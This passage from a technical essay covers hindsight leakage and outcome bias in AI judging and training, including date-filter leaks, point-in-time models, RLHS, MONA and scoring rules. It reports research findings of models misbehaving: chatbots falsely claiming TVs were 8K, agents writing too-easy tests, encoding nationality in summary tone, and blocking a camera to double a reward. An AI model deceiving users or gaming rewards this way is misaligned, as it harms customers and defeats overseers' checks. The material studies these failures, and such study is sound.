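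Researchers without a frozen archive often use a search engine's date filter. El Lahib and colleagues audited the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were known. They set the filter to the day each question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question. A language model given the answer then scored each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (the page revealed the answer).

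At least one page contained a major leak for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one gave the answer outright for 41% and 55%. The leaks got past the filter in several ways:

- A missile database first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023.
- A 2016 article had a list of related stories beside it, including one about a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
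- A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which told the reader that there hadn't been one.

To test whether the leaks mattered, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 events from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its average Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks or the answer. The clean pages hardly helped, and nearly all of the apparent skill came from leakage. The same model had rated the pages for leaks, and it may have misread some of them the same way both times. Its ratings matched those of human readers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

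The method can also be used on decision records. One reader who knows the outcome searches the material for traces of it, and a different judge grades the decision. As a second check, a forecaster that doesn't know the outcome can estimate its probability with and without the suspicious pages. If the estimates differ widely, those pages are worth rereading.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, avoided relying on date filters by recording search results while the answers were still unknown. From 14 September 2026, they sent the same initial queries to four search services every two days and saved the results, about 131,000 for 150 questions. Each saved page was therefore available on the day it was retrieved, whatever date it carries. When they repeated the queries after the events with date filters on, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

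Tao and colleagues point out that date filters can wrongly exclude pages as well as wrongly include them. A filter can let through a preview of a football match that somebody has since rewritten as a match report, but drop an undated page that anyone could have read at the time.

Nobody can go back and record the search for a decision made years ago, so the best substitutes are sources that keep dated versions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses archived news pages and past revisions of Wikipedia articles. *FutureSim* (2026) gives agents dated news articles and switches off web search. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) keeps live search but filters both the result summaries and the full pages that an agent opens, since either can reveal later information.

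Filtering can also remove evidence the judge needs. Suppose a newspaper's website wrongly reported on Monday that a bridge had closed, a haulage company relied on the report and sent its lorries the long way round, and the newspaper corrected the page on Tuesday. The judge needs Monday's version of the page, because the detour would be unexplained if the page were deleted and would look foolish if only the corrected version were kept.

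The choice of case can reveal the outcome even when the archive contains no later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given this question in 2025, with the information that the answer is already settled, can infer that it is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test had settled early in a similar way. Likewise, if someone submits a 30-year investment plan for review after four years because its result is known, the judge can guess that it failed. The remedy is to review only decisions whose outcome would be known by now whichever way they had turned out.

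### What the decision-maker had and what a search would have found

The set *K* contains everything that anyone could have known, which is far more than any decision-maker knows. A fair grade depends on two smaller collections. Let *H* be what the decision-maker actually had, including private information, and *S* what a reasonable search would have added. The information set is then

$$h=H\cup S.$$

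Suppose a farmers' cooperative pays a supplier 10,000 dollars in advance for seed because the price is 1,500 dollars below the next-best offer. It will lose the money if the supplier goes bankrupt before delivering, so paying in advance makes sense only if the chance of bankruptcy is below 1,500/11,500, or about 13%. The cooperative's files show years of punctual deliveries and support an estimate of 2%. But a creditor has asked a court 300 miles away to declare the supplier bankrupt, and anyone who knew this would put the chance at 60%.

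If the petition exists only on paper in the court's public register, a judge who counts everything public would call the payment reckless, while one who asks what a reasonable search would have found would call it sound. If the petition is the first result for the supplier's name on any search engine, the cooperative was careless, but a judge who looked only at the cooperative's files would miss that. If a former employee of the supplier had privately warned the cooperative's buyer, a judge who looked only at public sources would wrongly excuse the payment.

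How much searching is reasonable depends on the stakes. A clerk can reasonably spend an hour searching before paying 10,000 dollars, but not before buying a box of pens.

Tao and colleagues' results suggest that public availability is weak evidence that a searcher would have found a page. The four search services they compared returned largely different pages under the same search policy. Changing the service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models they tested. When the models did much worse than prediction markets, where people bet on events, public information the models had missed explained nearly three times as much of the gap as information they had misread.

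One way to estimate *S* is to give several searchers who don't know the outcome the frozen archive and the same amount of time. If nine out of ten find the bankruptcy petition, the cooperative should have found it too, but it is hard to blame the cooperative if only one does. As with Semelka's blinded radiologists, somebody still has to decide how to judge the cooperative when about half of the searchers succeed.

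The searchers should write their own queries, because a reviewer who knows about the bankruptcy will search for it. Tao and colleagues' plan is a reasonable starting point. A model writes up to four queries, which cover how the question will be settled, the latest news, how often similar events happen and why the expected result might not occur. No published study seems to have given a model judge the same decision with *H*, *h* and *K* in turn, so how much its grades would differ is unknown.

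### Training models on text up to a date

Removing later information from the record does not remove what a language-model judge learned in training. A *point-in-time model* is trained only on text that existed by a stated date, so its training data doesn't cover later events.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of language models with a cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each model first learns to predict the next word in dated web pages, news and scientific writing, none of it from after the model's cutoff. It then learns to follow instructions from examples of requests and good answers.

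Later knowledge can easily leak in at the second stage, because people or recent models write most such examples. He et al. had GPT-4.1 check each example for anything that became known or important after 1999. They kept only the roughly 425,000 examples that it cleared with the highest confidence, and used them for every model in the series.

They then tested whether each model's knowledge stopped at its cutoff date. In one test, the models had to fill in the latest name in a list of American presidents. In another, they had to complete sentences about events such as the 2008 financial crisis. The models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right for dates before their cutoffs, and none right for dates after.

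A model's failure to name the winner of an election held after its training cutoff is reassuring but not conclusive, because a weak model can fail for other reasons. The model with a 2020 cutoff gave George W. Bush's name where Barack Obama's belonged, so its failure to name the winner of the 2024 election is only weak evidence that its training data contains nothing later than the cutoff.

The twelve models in *DatedGPT* have training-data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained from scratch on about 100 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The researchers selected web pages by the date a program copied them. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything from 2016.

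For the instruction stage, a recent model turned each year's pages into about 60,000 questions and answers. It could use only words from the page, plus connecting words such as "and" or "they", and a script rejected pairs that broke this rule. The recent model still selected the topics, so the selection might reflect later knowledge.

The DatedGPT researchers tested the cutoffs with *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word of a text. They gave the models news headlines about listed companies from 2013 to 2024. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity began to rise around 2020 and kept rising, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is better evidence than a few questions about presidents, but perplexity is an average, so a few documents from after the cutoff in the training data would hardly change it.

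### How much ability the cutoff costs

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, tried to close the gap with ordinary models by training on much more text. Their largest model, PIT-4B, has 4 billion parameters and read a trillion tokens in date order, and they saved a copy at the end of each year. These are percentages of correct answers for the 2024 copy and for other models, on two tests and on average over seven:

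| Model | Parameters (billions) | Choosing the sensible ending to a description | Easy science questions | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 1.5 | 43.9 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| PIT-4B, 2024 cutoff | 4 | 72.2 | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, ordinary | 1 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ordinary | 4 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 69.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, ordinary | 7 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 66.1 |

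Kelly and colleagues conclude that a training cutoff requires giving up very little performance, which is fair for the test of sensible endings. On average, though, PIT-4B scores 11 points below an ordinary model of the same size and is level with one a quarter as large. The shortfall may not come from the cutoff itself, since the developers of ordinary models can also afford more and better-chosen text. The copies with early cutoffs were trained on less text than the 2024 copy, so anyone judging a decision from 2014 would have to use one of the copies with less training.

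Following instructions is at least as important for a judge. An automatic evaluator compared ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, an ordinary small model trained on about 31 times as much text. ChronoGPT-Instruct won between 12.6% and 16.8% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

The DatedGPT models averaged 39% to 42% on their own set of tests, about the same as ordinary models of their size. But they scored about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, which is no better than guessing. The ordinary small models scored barely higher, so size is probably the main cause. A model at this level couldn't judge whether a doctor had read a scan reasonably. All these models are also far weaker than the commercial models that people now use as judges.

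### The same headlines read with and without later knowledge

With a point-in-time series, researchers can compare two similar models, only one of which has read about later events. The DatedGPT paper makes this comparison on about 61,000 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024. Each model rated headlines as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price. One set of ratings always came from the model with a cutoff in the year before the headlines, and the other came from the 2024 model, which had read text from the years it was rating.

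The researchers then tested whether the 2024 model's ratings helped to predict the next day's return on the share once the earlier model's ratings were known. Leaving out the adjustments for company and date, the equation is

$$r=\beta_1 s^f+\beta_2\,(s^b-s^f)+\varepsilon,$$

where *r* is the return, *s<sup>f</sup>* is the rating without later knowledge, *s<sup>b</sup>* is the rating with it and *ε* is whatever the ratings don't explain. If later text added nothing useful, *β*<sub>2</sub> would be zero. It was 0.47 for the models trained to follow instructions. So when the 2024 model rated a headline one step higher than the earlier model did, the share's return the next day was on average 0.47 percentage points higher. A typical disagreement between the two, measured as one standard deviation, was worth 26.4 hundredths of a percentage point.

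Some of this may reflect better reading rather than memory, because scores on the general tests rose slightly from the 2013 model to the 2024 one. The researchers think better reading is unlikely to explain the result, since each model was trained from scratch on about the same amount of text.

Other comparisons found a smaller benefit from later knowledge. In a similar headline-sorting test by He and colleagues, the newest of their models was not the best in every period, so they consider the advantage modest. Kelly and colleagues built monthly share portfolios from their models' internal representations of news, and the portfolios made without later knowledge did about as well as those made with it. Yet later knowledge did help the same models when the DatedGPT researchers ran them through their headline test. Its effect evidently depends on the task, and none of these tasks was grading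 a decision.

### A strong judge, an ignorant judge or a later decision

Someone reviewing decisions from 2018 can use a strong model that may know how they turned out or a weak one that can't. The better choice depends partly on how many decisions they are reviewing. Suppose the strong model grades every decision that ended badly one point too low and also makes random errors of about one point. The weak model doesn't have this bias but makes random errors of about three points.

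For a single file, the strong judge's typical error is √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points, against 3 for the weak one. Averaging over 36 files with bad outcomes cuts the random error to a sixth but leaves the bias unchanged, so the strong judge's average is off by about 1.0 point and the weak judge's by 0.5. This assumes that the weak judge's errors are random. A model that can't follow a medical file may reward long notes or confident wording, and averaging won't correct that.

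Given the scores above, a weak point-in-time model is a poor choice for grading difficult work. It is more useful for estimating how much later knowledge affects grades. A researcher could give the same simple cases to two models from one series, one with a cutoff before the decisions and one with a cutoff after their outcomes. If the later model gives lower grades to the decisions that failed and higher grades to those that succeeded, memory of the outcomes is a likely reason.

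A strong point-in-time model would remove the dilemma, and one company claims to sell such models. Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, tested the company's Pitinf models, the largest of which has more than 500 billion parameters and a cutoff of January 2020. In a simulated trading exercise, DeepSeek 3.2 beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 20.7 percentage points in a period of 2021 that its training covered, but trailed it by 1.0 point in late 2024, after its cutoff. The largest Pitinf model beat the strategy by 6.0 points in the first period and 7.3 in the second. One would expect this from a capable model without later knowledge, but the exercise covered only five technology shares and two six-month periods. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept.

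The remaining option is to use the strongest judge available and give it only decisions made after its cutoff. Tao and colleagues apply this rule to forecasters, testing a model only on sets of questions that opened after its release. The judge must not have live web search, or it could look up the outcome. The record also has to include more background than usual, such as relevant new laws, because the judge might otherwise fault a company for obeying a law passed after the judge's cutoff.

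Saving the available information when a decision is made can't help with old decisions, and some results take years to arrive, but others come quickly. Tao and colleagues chose questions that would close within 14 days, and many decisions that agents make, such as bookings or repairs, turn out well or badly within a week. An organization that expects to review such decisions can save what its agent saw and what a standard search returned at the time.

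The organization should also keep the model it plans to use as a judge. Each new model's training data is likely to cover the outcomes of more past decisions, so by the time of the review, today's model may be the only strong judge whose training data doesn't include the outcome. Developers withdraw old commercial models, so a model that the organization can download and store is a safer choice, even if it is somewhat weaker.

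## Training a model on grades given after the outcome

A biased grade in a single review harms one decision-maker. Training a policy on grades in effect averages thousands of them, which removes random errors but keeps any error that recurs. Grades can therefore be wrong in most individual cases and still train a policy well, as long as their average for each action is correct.

### A flood barrier that isn't worth buying

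Suppose a policy must decide before each wet season whether to buy a temporary flood barrier for a warehouse. A flood has a probability of 0.05 and costs 100. The barrier costs 10 and prevents the whole loss. Skipping the barrier is right because the expected loss without it is 5, which is less than the barrier costs.

The simplest reward is the raw outcome, which is −10 with the barrier and either 0 or −100 without it. The mean of this reward is E[*U(o)* | *h*, *a*], the ex-ante value of the action, so skipping averages −5 and the barrier −10. But the reward for skipping has a standard deviation of about 22, more than four times the gap between the two averages, and each flood after skipping pushes the policy toward the barrier, the worse action. The policy learns to skip given enough seasons, but it takes about 76 seasons without the barrier to bring the standard error of the average reward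 for skipping down to half the gap.

Now suppose the reward is a grade from a judge who calls skipping the barrier negligent (0) after a flood and reasonable (1) otherwise. This is a more extreme form of the bias shown by the students who heard the Duluth flood trial. Skipping then gets a mean grade of 0.95. If the judge always gives the barrier 1, the policy learns to buy it every time, paying 10 to avoid an average loss of 5. More data won't help, because the grades themselves are biased and their average will stay near 0.95. Even a judge who took off only a tenth of a point after a flood would give skipping 0.995 on average, and training would still favour the barrier.

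The judge might also mark down precautions that turn out to be needless. If the barrier earns *g* when no flood comes, its mean grade is 0.05 + 0.95*g*, which falls below 0.95 once *g* is below about 0.947. The policy then learns to skip, which is right here, but only by luck. For a flood with probability *p*, the mean grades are

$$\text{skipping: } 1-p,\qquad \text{barrier: } p+(1-p)\,g,$$

so the policy buys the barrier when *p* is above (1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*). Neither the price of the barrier nor the cost of a flood appears in that threshold, which should be 10/100, or 10%. When *g* is 1, the policy buys barriers against any flood, however unlikely. When *g* is 0.5, the threshold is 33%, so the policy would accept a 30% chance of losing 100 to save 10. A *g* of 0.889 gives the right threshold for this barrier but the wrong one for a barrier that costs 20.

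Outcome bias would do no lasting harm if it raised and lowered grades in proportion to luck, because luck averages to zero. In the warehouse example, the judge would have to add a little to the grade after each dry season and take off 19 times as much after a flood. But nothing makes real judges match their credit and blame to the odds. In the Dutch abdominal pain case, the blame for a bad outcome was ten times the credit for a good one, so the two would cancel out only if about 9% of such patients did badly. Later information also sways model judges, but nobody seems to have measured whether their credit and blame would cancel out.

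### Showing the grader what the advice led to

Grading before the outcome is known can also train a model badly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's answers, usually right after reading them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the answer is advice, the reader has to guess how well it would work, and the answer can influence that guess. A shop's chatbot may get a better grade for claiming a television has the resolution a customer wants than for admitting it doesn't.

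In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing graders the consequences of a chatbot's advice before they grade it. Exposing real people to bad advice is slow and raises ethical problems, so the researchers simulated the consequences. A simulated customer questions the chatbot and then buys one of three products or none. A *world model*, a language model that predicts what happens next, then outputs whether the product met the customer's needs. A grader compares two such conversations only after seeing these outcomes.

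The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, both now old, and a larger Llama model acted as the grader and the world model. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the customer couldn't. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For buying a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,600 when a suitable product was available for $1,200 scored 0.75.

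Training Llama 2 on immediate grades raised its satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' real benefit fell to −0.71. Training it on grades given after the simulated consequences led to a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher benefit, 0.18. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three available were 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate grades said that two of them were, while the one trained on later grades said that none were. Results for restaurant recommendations and course advice followed the same pattern.

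The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3:

| | Trained on immediate grades | Trained on grades after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

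Before they learned the result, people could hardly tell the honest chatbot from the misleading one.

The chatbot in this experiment had the table of features, so the outcome, such as a customer finding that the television wasn't 8K, was fair evidence about what the chatbot had known. Luck played little part, except perhaps where the table didn't specify a feature. The experiment therefore doesn't show how graders would treat a chatbot that gave honest odds to a customer who was then unlucky.

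Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated consequences need not be accurate. The world model can simulate them without reading the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve its grade by making those claims more positive. When they used the small chatbot's own model to simulate consequences, customers still benefited, though by 0.12 instead of 0.18. But an inaccurate world model can still reward the wrong decisions. One that simulated a flood in 20% of seasons would make the barrier seem well worth its price.

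Simulation can also help a grader account for luck by showing many outcomes of the same decision. Over 100 simulated seasons without the barrier, about five floods would cost 500 in total, while a barrier every season would cost 1,000. A grader who sees both totals has little reason to call skipping the barrier negligent.

Later work supports the diagnosis behind RLHS. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested models on the shopping task, political questions and 2,400 new scenarios, and found that RLHF made the models significantly more indifferent to whether their statements were true.

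### Approving each step before its result

Rewarding a policy for its outcomes is riskier when the policy acts over several steps, because an early step can change how the final result is measured. The average measured outcome may then no longer reflect what anyone wanted. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

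Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to prevent this by keeping results out of the grades for earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits the action at step *i* only with

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A},$$

where *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is an overseer's approval. The approval is a forecast of how much the step will help later on. The overseer may think as far ahead as she likes, but may not use what actually followed.

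An overseer who knew the odds of a flood would give −5 for skipping the barrier and −10 for buying it, and these grades would not vary with what happened each season. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy if the overseer's approval always equals the reward that the best policy could expect to earn from then on. But an overseer who wrongly put the risk at 20% would teach the policy to buy the barrier, and no number of dry seasons would correct the policy unless she changed her forecasts.

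Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy to pass. For example, if the task is to check whether a triangle has two equal sides, a program that always returns "yes" will pass ten tests whose correct answer is "yes". The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests it had never seen.

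In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant with income barely above her expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but wrote that the same figures left an English applicant "very little disposable income." The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

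The third setting was a simple grid in which a policy was supposed to push one box into a hole. It could collect the reward twice by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results of a neural-network version, ordinary training led to this cheat in 91.5% of runs and MONA led to it in none.

In a variation on the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and based approval on whether the copy then made the right decision, rather than rating the summary directly. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because summaries that did so led to better results. A judge who grades early steps by the final outcome could reward the same trick without noticing.

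It is harder to show that MONA works with an imperfect overseer. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approvals in the grid and found that the policy could still learn the task without cheating, but sometimes had to look several steps ahead. Heath replaced the overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the policy never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. A policy that usually fails has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once.

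### When to use each method

RLHS and MONA address different failures, though their advice about outcomes seems opposite. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering or misleading people in a single answer, which is the problem RLHS is meant to solve. An overseer who approves advice because it sounds promising is in the same position as the customer without the table of features.

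Showing the grader the outcome is appropriate when the model being trained has information that the grader lacks, the outcome reveals that information, and the model can't affect how anyone measures or simulates the outcome. Luck should also have little effect on the outcome, or the grader should see enough outcomes to average it out. If the grader can check a claim directly, such as by reading a table of features, she has less need for hindsight.

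Grading with foresight is better when the policy takes many steps and could interfere with the measurement, if the overseer understands the steps well enough to forecast their value. But the policy won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. In 2025 they thought developers probably didn't need MONA yet and should first improve their monitoring.

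There are also compromises between the two. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. They think the overseer should often predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the policy does next. Simulating how the policy would finish the task is less safe. They think it gives up most of the benefit, although the policy can't exploit anything the simulator leaves out.

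### A judge who names the right door

Instead of giving a number, some judges name the action the policy should have taken. When the judge knows the outcome, this does a different kind of harm than a numerical grade does.

Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. The policy can open a door at once or pay 1 to look behind them first. Looking first earns 9 every time. A judge who knows where the prize was will say "open the left door" in half of the cases and "open the right door" in the other half. The judge never recommends looking, because paying 1 to look is a waste if you already know the answer. The policy can't tell the cases apart in advance, so it can best copy this advice by choosing each door half the time, which earns 5 on average.

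Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between such a teacher's behaviour and what the student learns the *imitation gap*. They prove that a student who copies perfectly ends up with the average of the teacher's choices over everything the student can't distinguish:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid h)=E\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)\mid h\right].$$

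Here *s* is the full situation, which is available only to the teacher, and *π* is the probability of choosing an action. In the example, *s* includes where the prize is, and the average gives left and right a probability of one half each.

Their own example has a similar structure. One door opens with a long fixed code and pays 1. One of the other doors pays 2, the rest lose 2, and the winning door changes each time. A teacher who knows the winning door always opens it. With four doors, a student who copies the teacher without knowing the winning door loses 0.67 on average, although learning the code would earn 1.

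In experiments, imitation alone scored −0.59, methods that combined it with ordinary rewards reached only −0.17, and ordinary rewards alone scored 0. Rewards value the code correctly, but a policy has to try an action before it can be rewarded for it, and it is very unlikely to find a long code by chance. With only two doors and the option to look, a policy would soon discover the better strategy. Copying an informed expert often takes less computation than learning from rewards, and *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between them as a trade-off.

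Weihs and colleagues trained the student to copy the teacher only where the student could reproduce the teacher's choice from what it could see, and to learn from rewards elsewhere. The student scored 1, the best possible score without knowing the winning door. In the two-door example, a policy trained this way would learn from rewards whether to look, then copy the judge once it had seen the prize.

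Developers of language models face the same problem in *self-distillation*. One copy of a model, the teacher, reads a reference solution, and another copy, the student, learns to predict the teacher's words without seeing it. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two on attempts the student had got wrong. The teacher went on to reach the correct answer in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. When given an unrelated solution, the teacher did so in only 32%, so its advantage came from the reference solution rather than from greater skill.

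*PAST* (2026) proves with a simple task that a student may learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. The student has to write a row of digits that are either all ones or all zeros, and begins by choosing each digit at random. The teacher has a random digit that the student can't see, and writes it in every position. The student can't predict that digit from the row so far, so copying the teacher leaves it choosing at random. For a row of ten, it succeeds about once in 500 attempts. The teacher never demonstrates the rule that the student needs, which is to repeat the first digit.

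According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, the final answer is the riskiest thing to show a teacher model, because a teacher that has been given the answer stops expressing doubt and the student learns to skip a stage of reasoning it needs. *DOPD* (2026) found that giving extra information only to the teacher helped slightly at first but made the student worse later in training.

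Hindsight can still be useful in training. *AHEAD* (2026) gave a model hints about what it should have done at the steps where it went wrong. The model's final score was 94.5, compared with 81.2 for training on ordinary rewards. The hints may have helped because many of the mistakes were visible at the time, unlike the prize's location. *AdviSD* (2026) labels its hindsight notes as unavailable when the decision was made and tells the teacher not to use future facts in advice about earlier steps. Developers should test whether the teacher follows this instruction, because it requires ignoring known information.

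### A critic that knows where the prize is

Many training systems include a *critic*, which estimates how much reward the policy will earn from its present situation. In one common method, the algorithm credits an action with

$$A=r+V_{\text{after}}-V_{\text{before}},$$

where *r* is the immediate reward and *V* is the critic's estimate before or after the action. Developers often let the critic use hidden information during training, such as the place of the prize, since the finished policy will work without the critic.

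Suppose the critic's only input is that the prize is on the left, so it lacks the policy's observations. Looking doesn't move the prize, so the critic's estimate is the same before and after the policy looks. If the policy nearly always guesses, that estimate is about 5. Looking then gets a credit of −1 + 5 − 5 = −1, while guessing gets an average credit of 5 − 5 = 0. Training therefore discourages looking, even though it is the better action.

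*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) identified fundamental problems with critics of this kind and proposed correcting them by giving the critic the policy's history as well as the hidden state. A critic with both predicts that a policy will earn about 5 if it has not looked and 10 if it has. Looking then gets −1 + 10 − 5 = 4, which is its advantage over guessing.

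The critic's hidden knowledge does no harm in this version because, for any given history, its estimates average to what someone who knew only that history would expect, just as raw outcomes average to the ex-ante value. A judge who knows the outcome should likewise read everything the policy had seen before each step. Otherwise, the judge can't credit the policy for finding things out.

A full history can be long. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) proves that the policy's internal memory, combined with the hidden state, can replace the full history without introducing bias. In a simulated chase around a wall, a critic given both did slightly better than one given only the hidden state.

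### Rewarding probabilities

A formula like the one Turtel and colleagues used can reward a stated probability without a verdict on whether it was reasonable. Such a formula is a *strictly proper scoring rule* if only the honest probability earns the highest average reward, as it does under the negative Brier score. If an event really has probability *q* and the policy states *p̂*, the average reward is

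$$-\left[q(1-\hat p)^2+(1-q)\hat p^2\right]=-(\hat p-q)^2-q(1-q).$$

The last term comes from chance and can't be avoided. The policy can change only the first term, which is zero when *p̂* = *q*. For the flood, an honest forecast of 5% scores −0.0475 on average, and an exaggerated forecast of 20% scores −0.07.

The policy can then decide by comparing the expected loss with the cost of the barrier, so nobody has to rate its choice after a flood. If the chance of a flood is 5%, the expected loss is 5 and the barrier costs 10, so the policy skips the barrier.

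*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right yes-or-no answer and 0 for a wrong one should make a model overconfident. If an event has a 70% chance, a model that says yes 70% of the time is right in 58% of cases, while one that always says yes is right in 70%, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Subtracting the model's own probability for the chosen answer from the reward fixes this, and on average moves the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score would.

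Small changes to a proper rule can also make it improper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of zero for an event that happens scores negative infinity. Developers prevent this by setting a minimum probability, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, notes that the resulting score is no longer exactly proper.

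In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and others used the Brier reward to train a model with 14 billion parameters. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a model of this size trained on proper scores matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often events happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5% to 10% in work by Turtel and colleagues.

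*FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent on questions that were still open and gave it a reward based on the Brier score once the answers were known. It reports gains over eight days of training, measured on the same 500 questions. Because the questions were open, the agent couldn't look up the answers. When developers train on past questions instead, a proper score gives a higher reward to an agent that finds a leaked answer than to one that forecasts honestly. *AlphaBet*'s proof that its reward favours the best forecaster assumes no such leakage.

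A proper score also can't ensure good reasoning. The survey warns that rewarding a model for a single realized outcome can teach it to rationalize outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* reports that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough training. A likely reason is that models can memorize the answers to questions they see repeatedly, and a forecast of 0% or 100% earns the best score when the answer is already known. Stopping training early can help.

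Rare events are especially hard to learn from. A forecast of 5% for the flood scores only 0.0025 higher on average than a forecast of 0%, and the difference varies so much by chance that its standard error takes about 300 seasons to fall to half that average. Yet the choice between 5% and 0% matters if a flood would cost 1,000 instead of 100, because at 5% the barrier would then be worth buying.

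Finally, a forecast about an action can be scored only if somebody takes the action. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a message sent to one department, which shows whether that department was the right one but not which other department would have been right. If the warehouse owner raises the barrier and the building stays dry, the owner may never learn whether it would have flooded without the barrier. A policy of always buying the barrier may therefore never produce evidence that the barrier is usually unnecessary.
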